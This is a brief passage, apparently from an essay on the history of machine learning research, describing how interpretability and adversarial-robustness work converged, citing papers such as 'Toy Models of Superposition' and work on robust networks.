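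By then, papers that drew on both fields were no longer unusual. *Improving Interpretability via Regularization of Neural Activation Sensitivity* (2022) cites both *Feature Visualization* and Mądry and his colleagues' work on robust networks. Olah, who in 2017 had wanted to move past adversarial examples, co-authored *Toy Models of Superposition*, in which Elhage and colleagues tested whether superposition makes small models easier to fool.
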